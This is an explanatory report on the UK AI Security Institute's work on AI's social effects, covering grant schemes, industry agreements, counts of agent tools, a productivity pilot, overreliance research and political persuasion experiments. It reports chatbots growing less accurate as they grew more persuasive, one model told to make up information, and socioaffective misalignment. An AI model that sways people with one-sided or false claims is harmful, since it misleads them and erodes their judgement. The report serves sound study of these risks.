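AISI expected insights from the projects within 12 months, or by about April 2026. By late October 2026 it had published no post about their results. The research teams may have published papers, but AISI has not said what it learned from the round as a whole or whether any policy changed because of it.

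The second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million. It was the first scheme AISI launched under its new name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes it as a way to protect critical systems, prevent misuse and make the public more willing to adopt AI. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Only one of the fund's four priorities concerns resilience. The other three, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, are safeguards against misuse, protocols for controlling AI systems, and alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people intend.

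AISI revised the Challenge Fund's priorities after three months to match its research agenda, as it explained in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. In July 2025 it added that the fund would support research on the Societal Resilience team's four priorities, so academics could apply for money to study overreliance or emotional dependence. By then AISI had received more than a hundred applications. The government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but AISI has published no list of winners on its grants page or its blog, so outsiders can't tell how much of the £5 million went to social research.

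AISI has gathered far more money for alignment. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a fund that it runs with outside partners, had grown to £27 million, with 60 projects chosen, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is nearly seven times the most that the Systemic AI Safety round could have cost, but the partners supplied some of the money, so the difference doesn't reflect the government's priorities alone.

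### Research agreements with companies

AI companies know much more than the government about how people use their products, and AISI has made agreements with three of them that partly concern social effects. The broadest is the December 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, under which the two sides plan joint research on safety, security and societal resilience. Google DeepMind also agreed to give AISI priority access to its most advanced models and to exchange technical information on real-world impacts, including economic effects.

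One of the joint subjects is what Google DeepMind (2025) calls socioaffective misalignment, in which AI may behave in ways that don't align with people's wellbeing even though it follows their instructions correctly. Gradual disempowerment can also happen without AI disobeying anyone. Google DeepMind also plans to simulate real-world tasks to explore AI's effects on the economy. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists this economic research, from which the institute hopes to learn about the long-term labour market. It does not list socioaffective misalignment among the initial areas, so that research may matter more to the company or may start later.

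An evaluator that works with a company may find it harder to criticise the company's models. Fortune (2025) put this concern to William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility, who did not directly address AISI's objectivity. He said that the research is separate from the two organisations' other dealings and concerns future questions rather than present models. Neither organisation pays the other, and the researchers will publish their results. Publication would let other scientists check the joint studies, but it would not protect AISI's separate tests of Google's models, which depend on the company's willingness to keep providing access.

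The May 2026 agreement with Microsoft has a narrower social component. *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this component as research on how conversational AI interacts with users "in sensitive contexts". Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* uses the same phrase. AISI classes the research as societal resilience, although a study of how a chatbot treats a vulnerable person could equally count as human influence research. In February 2026 AISI also announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, on the security and social implications of voice AI. None of the later headlines or summaries on AISI's blog mentions results from these three agreements.

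### How much of AISI's published work is about society?

The AI Security Institute's blog had 97 posts on 26 October 2026. The institute labels five of them Human Influence and four others Societal Resilience, so the two streams account for about 9% of the total. Eight of these nine were among the 72 posts published after the institute changed its name in February 2025, and the other was among the 25 published before.

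Societal resilience's share looks smaller on a closer look at the posts. The AI Security Institute used the label twice in 2025, for the introduction to the team and for a post on how AI might enable future crimes. The two 2026 posts under that label describe a method for measuring AI's help with fraud and cybercrime, and the institute's study of 177,000 tools for AI agents. Only the agent tools study reports what people delegate to AI in ordinary use.

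A broader count comes to 16 posts, about one in six, by including the workplace productivity study and six posts about grants, company agreements and the response to AI-made child abuse images. Most of the rest are about cyberattacks, safeguards, control of AI systems and testing methods.

Counting posts is a crude measure, because a short notice about a partnership counts as much as an experiment with thousands of participants. It also misses some finished research. The Human Influence team's 2026 advert cites three example studies: one on persuasion, one on how people follow personal advice from chatbots, and one that follows people over time as they form relationships with humanlike AI. Only the persuasion study has its own post. AISI lists its research papers separately, and its staff also publish elsewhere, as Anselmetti did with the resilience framework.

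The count also leaves out advice to government, although AISI lists keeping officials informed as the first of its three main routes to impact. For example, a confidential briefing on emotional dependence could lead to a change in the law without appearing on a blog.

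## How much work and decision-making is being handed to AI?

Nobody has a full count of the decisions people hand to AI, but AISI tracks the software tools that let AI agents do things for people, such as send an email or make a payment. The number of public tools grew about 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, and a growing share of the tools developers downloaded let agents change things as well as read them. Most of this activity was in software development, and the data don't measure how often a person still approves what an agent does. AISI has also tested whether AI makes people more productive at common work tasks, but it has published no measurement of overreliance in energy, healthcare or any other critical sector.

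### How AISI counts agent tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions it can call to search the web, edit a file or transfer money. Many developers connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post from spring 2026, compares MCP to a universal plug. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which packages one or more tools for a service such as a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet. Any compatible agent can then use those tools.

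Developers publish many of these servers on open sites such as GitHub, so AISI can study them without asking companies for private data. Its researchers collect the listings and have a language model classify each one by what it lets an agent do. People then classify a sample to check the model's classifications. The researchers also compare releases from month to month.

The method can pick up a trend early. For example, a server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots four and eight months later. But a listing only describes what an agent could do with a tool, so it doesn't show that any agent has used it.

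### The finance study

AISI first published results from this method in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The researchers picked out more than 1,000 finance servers from 27,899 listings and sorted them into five levels of autonomy, from reading stock prices at level 1 to unrestricted use of a computer at level 5. Servers at levels 4 and 5, which can carry out transactions, made up a growing share of new releases between December 2024 and July 2025, with the sharpest increase in the final month of that period.

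AISI calls this an early sign that people are giving AI systems broader powers to act in finance. The report's summary makes a stronger claim, describing agents as "increasingly entrusted with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers". The study can't support that wording because AISI counted new listings, not transfers, and did not check whether the servers worked as their publishers described. The share could also have risen because developers had already built enough tools for reading stock prices and moved on to something else.

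### The study of 177,000 tools

The larger study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), covers every kind of work. It started with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Stein removed duplicates, GitHub projects that no user had starred, and pages that turned out not to be servers. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

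A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each tool by its direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or steering a drone. The model also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser and so lets the agent visit almost any website.

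To find out what kind of work the tools support, Stein matched them to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and tasks. O\*NET includes a survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's money and reputation. Stein used the answers to estimate whether a tool supports low-, medium- or high-stakes work.

Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items to check the model. They agreed with it 81% of the time on direct impact and 78% of the time on the broad field of work. Six of them also checked whether items were narrow-purpose or general-purpose, and agreed with the model 72% of the time. That result is weak because random guessing between two answers would produce agreement about half the time.

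Stein estimated use from downloads at two registries where developers get software packages. He could match only a fifth of the servers to download figures, but their monthly downloads rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. The share for general-purpose tools rose less, from 41% to 50%, and almost all of those downloads involved action tools.

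The shift towards action is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in what developers want agents to do. Its exact size is uncertain, because Stein had to count each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. A popular browser-control server with many action tools can therefore raise action's share a lot, even if agents mostly use it to read web pages.

Downloads are also only a rough measure of how much people use agents. A programmer who installs the same server on ten new machines may add ten downloads, while someone who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot adds none. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what businesses use every day.

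### Which work agents are doing

Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools, and servers mainly for such work account for 90% of downloads. In a separate breakdown by occupation, computer and mathematical jobs account for 92% of downloads but less than 2% of the world's workers. On this evidence, people are handing tasks to agents quickly in one small part of the economy and much less elsewhere. Gradual disempowerment would require people to hand over tasks this way across most kinds of work.

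Business management, finance and customer service make up 18% of published tools but only about 4% of tool downloads. The earlier finance study counted only listings, so its figures may not reflect how much the tools are used. Developers seem much keener to build financial tools than other people are to install them, at least from public registries. Banks may also use private tools that do not appear in either study's data.

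Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems management. Finance has more tools for high-stakes jobs than this overall pattern would predict. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools usually help with lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions, so doctors who use them hand over some work but still make the decision.

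AI is also helping to make the tools. Among servers created in January 2025, 6% showed signs of AI assistance in their first month, and by February 2026 this had risen to 62%. The true figures are probably higher, because Stein counted only cases where a coding agent left a labelled trace. A person may still have decided what to build in every case, but how fast agents gain new abilities now depends less on how long people take to write tools.

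These trends may eventually make the method useless. A list of tools reveals little about an agent that does everything through a web browser, and nothing about one that writes private tools as it needs them. Stein acknowledges both problems and suggests tracking the written instructions that people give agents for particular jobs.

Stein cites Kulveit and colleagues when he discusses what might happen if agents replaced people on a large scale. Agents would act faster and more uniformly than people do, and without human involvement. He describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far. His data show that the means of replacing people are spreading, but not how many people agents have replaced.

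### Classifying a payment tool

Stein's instructions to the classifying model include the example of base-mcp, a server that lets an agent use Base, a cryptocurrency network. Its tools can check a wallet's balance, look up a transaction, estimate a fee, send money, and create or use automated contracts. To set it up, the owner supplies the wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments.

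Checking the balance only reads data, so it would count as perception. Sending money changes something outside the agent, so it is an action. The server as a whole is narrow-purpose because it works only on Base. Stein also rates servers from 0 to 4 for payment autonomy, and base-mcp gets a 4 because the agent already has the key and can send money without approval from a payment company or anyone else. A server that can only display bank balances and past transactions gets a 1.

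This scale differs from the five levels that AISI used in the finance study:

| Level | Finance study, December 2025 | Payment scale, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | No payment function |
| 1 | Reads a trusted source, such as stock data | Shows payment information only |
| 2 | Reads and analyses without restriction | Creates a payment request or link |
| 3 | Enables transactions, for example by managing logins | Pays through another company, such as PayPal |
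| 4 | Carries out transactions within limits, such as cryptocurrency transfers | Pays directly, with full control |
| 5 | Acts without restriction, for example by using a computer | Not used |

The scales differ most on general computer use. It was the highest level in the finance study, but a server that lets an agent run any command on a computer scores 0 on the payment scale because it isn't built for payments. An agent that controls a browser could still log in to a bank and send money, so the payment scale misses some of the agents with the most freedom.

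The number of servers that can execute payments rose roughly 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of agent tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so the increase is not good evidence that developers have turned towards payments in particular. Stein found a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse.

"Payment autonomy" is also a slightly misleading name because, as Stein explains, an agent's autonomy depends on how its owner sets it up, not on which tools it has. The owner of a base-mcp wallet could require the agent to ask before every transfer. In a survey Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A score of 4 therefore measures only how much control an owner could give an agent.

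Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. The closest AISI has come to this is its count of payment servers, which doesn't include amounts. Stein proposes tracking agents' share of all transactions as a next step. That would require data from banks or payment companies. AISI already works on the monitoring project with the Bank of England, which can ask the firms it regulates for information. Stein sees the tool counts as an early scan that should lead to interviews and more detailed usage data.

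### The workplace productivity pilot

AISI has also measured how much AI helps people with their work. On 2 February 2026 it published *AI and the future of work*, a pilot study carried out with the government's new Future of Work Unit. AISI recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and aimed for a representative sample of the British workforce. It randomly gave some of them access to a language model released in early 2025, while a control group worked without AI. Everyone received a short tutorial first.

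The researchers wanted results that would apply to many jobs, so they took O\*NET's four categories of general work activities and chose the activity in each that appears in the most occupations. For each activity, they designed a realistic task that required no specialist knowledge. AI graders marked the answers, and people marked a sample to check the AI's marking.

The researchers measured the quality of the work, the time it took, and the number of points scored per minute. The table gives the differences between the group with AI and the group without it:

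| Activity | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |
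| All four together | +25% | No clear change | +61% |

The 61% rise in points per minute is the most striking figure but the least useful, because a score of 10 in five minutes counts the same as a score of 20 in ten. Most employers would prefer one good report to two poor ones. The rise is also probably due largely to the fourth task, the only one where points per minute clearly improved. The 25% rise in quality is easier to interpret. AISI describes all the results as preliminary because the sample was small and the estimates are very uncertain.

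Planning and prioritising is the activity closest to making decisions, and AI gave no measurable help with it. AISI attributes this to the task calling for open-ended strategic proposals, which models handled less well than questions with definite answers. Human and AI graders also agreed less about this task than about the others, so a real improvement would have been harder to detect. The model is now well over a year old and newer ones are much more capable, so the result is a poor guide to how much AI would help with planning today.

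The pilot can't show whether people relied on AI too much. If a participant copied the model's answer without reading it, the score would still go up whenever the answer was good. AISI also didn't report what happened when people lost access to the model. To learn whether people could go back to doing the work themselves, researchers could have one group use AI and another work without it for several months, then test both groups without it.

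Higher productivity also doesn't determine what happens to jobs. An employer could use the time saved to produce more, to shorten the working week or to employ fewer people. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* similarly says the effects of more capable AI would depend on how widely employers adopt it, how workers adapt and what policies the government chooses.

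AISI planned to add more work activities and to test AI agents on the same tasks with minimal human input. The agent tests would be more relevant to gradual disempowerment because they would show which tasks employers could give to AI entirely. AISI had not posted a follow-up on its blog by 26 October 2026.

### Overreliance in critical sectors

The AI Security Institute (AISI) made overreliance in critical sectors a priority in July 2025, but its blog lists no study of the subject. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a passage on critical infrastructure, but it covers only the finance study. AISI has so far published no figures, then, on how often a grid operator or a doctor accepts bad advice from AI, or how they would manage without it.

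Two AISI researchers, Merlin Stein and Andrew Strait, helped write *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes overreliance in a particular case, such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a lasting habit of using AI in place of one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other. For example, an engineer who follows an accurate system for ten years may never accept a wrong answer but may still become unable to do the job alone.

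People have lost skills to machines before, often with little harm. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that few people need to worry if calculators have slowed their mental arithmetic. A calculator is highly reliable and replaces one narrow skill, and the stakes are usually low. Language models are less reliable and can weaken reasoning, writing and judgement all at once. People need those abilities to notice when a model is wrong, so losing them can make the next mistake harder to catch. More reliable models would make fewer mistakes but would also give people less reason to practise.

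For critical sectors, Ibrahim and colleagues mainly describe what could go wrong. If many hospitals or utilities buy the same system, they may all make the same error at once. In financial markets, several AI systems could misread the same news and cause a sudden crash.

The paper's own data come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Three language models read 1,339 reports from 2015 to 2025, and an incident counted as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of these incidents rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. The rise may therefore reflect wider use of AI or more reporting, rather than people becoming less careful. The count also covers only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it would miss an organisation that depended completely on a system that worked.

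*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes directly testing whether people recognise mistakes in advice from AI. The paper defines people as over-reliant if they trust the advice when they would have decided better on their own. Stein was a co-author, and the lead author, Rosco Hunter, later worked at AISI. A hospital could run such a drill much as it runs a fire drill. It could also switch the system off for a shift to see whether staff could still do the work, which would be a better test of dependence. AISI has not announced either kind of drill on its blog.

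The AI Security Institute (AISI) used its 2025 grants to fund outside research on parts of the problem. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has a project on AI in high-hazard industries, and the company Newtons Tree is working on the oversight of language models in medicine. A team led from King's College London, with a maritime company and a robotics company, is studying the skills people need to work safely with AI-controlled machines. These projects could produce the evidence from real workplaces that AISI's own studies lack.

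## How strongly can AI change people's beliefs in an experiment?

In AISI's experiments, a chatbot that spent about ten minutes arguing for one side of a British political issue raised people's agreement with that side by roughly 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. By 2026 the leading models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Most of the change faded within months. The models seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

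### How researchers measure a change of mind

These experiments share a basic design. Participants rate how far they agree with a few statements about an issue, and the researchers average the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to either a chatbot instructed to persuade them or a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Everyone rates the statements again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' final average scores.

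In an invented example, 2,000 people give their views on building more nuclear power stations, and both groups start with an average score of 48. After talking to the chatbot, the first group averages 60. The control group, which chatted about gardening, averages 50. The first group has risen by 12 points, but the control group has also risen by 2, so people would probably have moved a little anyway, perhaps because answering the questions once had made them think. The effect is therefore 60 − 50, or 10 points.

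Random assignment rarely produces groups that match exactly. If the chatbot group had started 2 points higher by chance, the chatbot would not have caused all of the final gap, so researchers also adjust for each person's first score.

An effect of 10 points is an average shift, and doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the group could have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move. The second case would be a much more dramatic change for the people who moved.

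The size of an effect also depends on what the control group did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on American issues and had some control participants watch an unrelated video. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read one-sided material, which is harder for a chatbot to outperform. A small effect in their study could reflect a more persuasive chatbot than a large effect in another, so comparing results within one study is safer than comparing them across several.

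### What makes a model more persuasive?

The largest of these studies, by AISI and four universities, is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It had 76,977 participants and analysed about 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models, which argued for 707 political positions from both left and right. *Science* published the study on 4 December 2025, and the government's science department paid for it, according to Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

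Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across all the versions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person, to find out which of these mattered:

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
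|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to build the model | 1.6 (predicted) | 10.6 |
| A hundred times more computing power | 3.2 (predicted) | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
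| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were probably the same size, but they differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed in the seven months between the versions. OpenAI may have made the model much more persuasive unintentionally, since making a chatbot's answers fuller or more confident could have that effect.

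The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. They had some models imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, which made no clear difference. They also trained a separate model, known as a reward model, to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government would therefore not need access to a leading company's model to be this persuasive.

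AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, attributes the gains to "post-training on validated examples of persuasive conversations". That is a little misleading, because models that simply imitated successful examples became almost no more persuasive. The gains came from using the reward model, which was also trained on past conversations, to choose among new drafts.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people have feared since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy claimed to have targeted voters using their personal data. In the simplest version, the model saw the person's first score and their explanation of it. Other versions added nine details such as age, ideology and party. None of the methods gained more than 1 point, which suggests that the same arguments work on most people. However, the researchers did not test a chatbot that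 had talked to someone for months, which could know far more about that person than a short questionnaire reveals.

Combining the best settings produced an effect of 15.9 points, and about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because those people had more room to move towards the chatbot's position.

### Conversations and written messages

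Hackenburg and colleagues also asked some participants to read a persuasive message of about 200 words, written by the same kind of model. GPT-4.5's message had an effect of 6.9 points, and the effect of a conversation with it was 3.6 points (52%) larger. With GPT-4o, the effect of a conversation was 2.9 points (41%) larger than that of a message.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), published in Transformer in September 2026, gives the same percentages but attributes them to a study of more than 42,000 people. The article links to the Science paper and also mentions 19 models, so it is describing the same study, not a separate AISI one. The lower figure may count each person once. The paper's total is the sum of its three samples, so it would count anyone who took part in more than one experiment more than once.

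The comparison doesn't prove that back-and-forth discussion causes the difference. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, but the conversations lasted nine minutes, so participants who talked to the chatbot also encountered much more material. A fairer test would compare a conversation with an essay containing the same claims.

When the researchers contacted participants about a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. An initial change of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4, which is still noticeable for a single short conversation.

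### Why did facts work better than psychological tactics?

The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others had it tell stories, show that other people agreed, or present the position in terms of the listener's own moral values (moral reframing). One used deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length. Instructions to provide facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic set. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less effective than the basic set.

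To investigate why, the researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. Professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample and got similar results. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

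These results support earlier findings that new information shifts people's beliefs in the direction it supports, whatever they believed before. Political psychologists have long disagreed about this. Some argue that people protect their political group's views by dismissing evidence against them, in which case appeals to values or identity should work better than facts. The small benefit from personalisation also supports the earlier findings, because if people responded to arguments in very different ways, knowing more about them should have helped the model more.

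The results may also reflect what language models are good at. A model can immediately produce relevant facts on almost any subject. But a story about personal hardship may be less moving when it comes from a machine, and people may see AI as less empathetic than a human listener. Deep canvassing also devotes part of a short conversation to listening, which leaves less time for argument. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the tactics might work better when people use them.

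The number of claims explains a lot of the variation in persuasion, but the researchers did not set that number directly. Telling a model to use evidence could also change its tone or the length of its replies. A later AISI study found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, so length alone is unlikely to explain the variation.

### More persuasive, less accurate

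The researchers also checked whether the models' claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and its scores closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. That threshold is generous, since a claim only slightly more right than wrong would pass.

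Accuracy fell when the models became more persuasive. Instructions to use facts reduced the share of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The same instructions reduced GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Choosing drafts with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

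With the most persuasive combinations of settings, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. With the average combination, it made 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The evidence doesn't suggest that the models persuaded people by lying. Across all the versions tested, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

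AISI suggests that a model trying to supply as many facts as possible may run out of reliable ones. If that is right, models that know more, or are instructed to check each claim, could be both persuasive and accurate. In AISI's later comparison with human experts, some models were more accurate on average than the experts and others were far less accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may therefore result from how companies build and instruct their models, and need not be permanent.

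### AI against expert persuaders

The Science paper suggested that AI might out-persuade even the best human persuaders, because no person can produce information so quickly. Its lead researcher then tested this idea in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 and revised in November. The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

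In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which. The AI followed the information-heavy instructions that had worked best before. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
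| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Instructions to use information | 12.9 |

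The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and they had chosen the ten issues themselves. The researchers offered a top prize of £1,000 and paid the debaters and tournament players a bonus that depended on how they did relative to AI. The canvassers lacked some of their usual advantages because they normally speak to people, but here they had to type. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human replies, so nobody could paste in a prepared answer. The study is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, but much weaker evidence about persuasion in person, such as on a doorstep or in a courtroom.

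Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the average for AI in the first two experiments, so AI's lead wasn't the result of a few weak opponents. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, which was 4 points below AI's average.

During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on people's views rose by only about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points.

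The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held its replies to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, whereas the AI without limits produced 294 words in under a second. The limits cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Its partners also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but found it more humanlike.

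The tie suggests that AI's advantage comes from how much it can say rather than from greater rhetorical skill. But the researchers limited speed and length together, so they can't tell which mattered more. Tying with champion debaters who have practised for hours is also impressive for a system under those limits, and one operator can run thousands of copies at once.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and they don't know whether repeated conversations, such as daily chatbot use, would prevent the decline.

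AISI doesn't allow the researchers to release most of the transcripts. Many contain personal information, and transcripts labelled with how much each conversation changed someone's mind could help people train more persuasive models. The restriction is sensible, but other scientists have to rely mostly on AISI's own measurements of what the persuaders did.

### Getting people to act

A change of opinion may have little practical effect unless it leads to action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a model about one of eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on another website. A conversation about the cause raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in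 one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on people's opinions and its effect on their actions. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined several techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points. However, all eight strategies had similar effects on signing, so a correlation would be hard to detect even if one existed.

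The model changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause. It increased signing mainly among people who already did, so it mostly helped existing supporters act on their views.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues drew on this research in their fourth experiment, where AI competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

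Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The paper's abstract calls the AI nearly three times as effective, though these figures give a ratio slightly above three. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and donors gave more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either.

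Giving a signature or a few pence is a small commitment, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations. The experiments don't show whether such effects would appear when people aren't paid to listen.

### Does changing your mind because of information reduce your agency?

Someone who supports a policy because they learned it costs less than they thought is exercising agency. Simon counts this as persuasion, not manipulation. On this view, a large effect in an experiment could be good news, because it would mean that people listen to evidence.

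Some of the findings fit this view. AI outperformed human persuaders by more among people who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if they were learning something. In the petition study, the versions that participants said had taught them more also changed opinions more. Information about the people they were trying to persuade helped the models little, and tactics aimed at people's values worked poorly.

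But the models presented only one side. Someone who hears 37 claims for a policy and none against it may reason well about each claim and still form a distorted view of the policy. The researchers chose which position a model would defend, and on average opinions moved toward it. If only one party had such a system, it could decide which way most voters' opinions moved, even if each voter was thinking for themselves.

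The pace of the conversations also makes it hard to inspect each claim. Thirty-seven claims in about 14 minutes is more than two a minute, and the participant has to write replies too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, but they can't tell from their data which are right. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases people are responding to reasons. But they might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, and AI can produce a long list for almost any position.

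Participants in the expert study could barely tell when a persuader was wrong, which weakens the argument that persuasion by information is harmless. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones, and were about as persuasive. Participants could in principle have inspected and rejected the false reasons, but they mostly did not.

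This loss of agency can happen without deliberate manipulation. A model that has run out of accurate facts may make false claims without intending to deceive, but the listener still reaches a conclusion they might have rejected if they had known the truth. Tests that look only for manipulative tactics would therefore miss part of the problem.

How much agency people lose also depends on what they would have heard otherwise. Human campaigners select and distort facts too, and a voter who talks to an accurate but one-sided chatbot instead of reading a misleading leaflet may be better informed. But if people can't tell which claims are true, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the accuracy of what they hear depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the model. Those people would then have some control over public opinion even if they never tried to change it.

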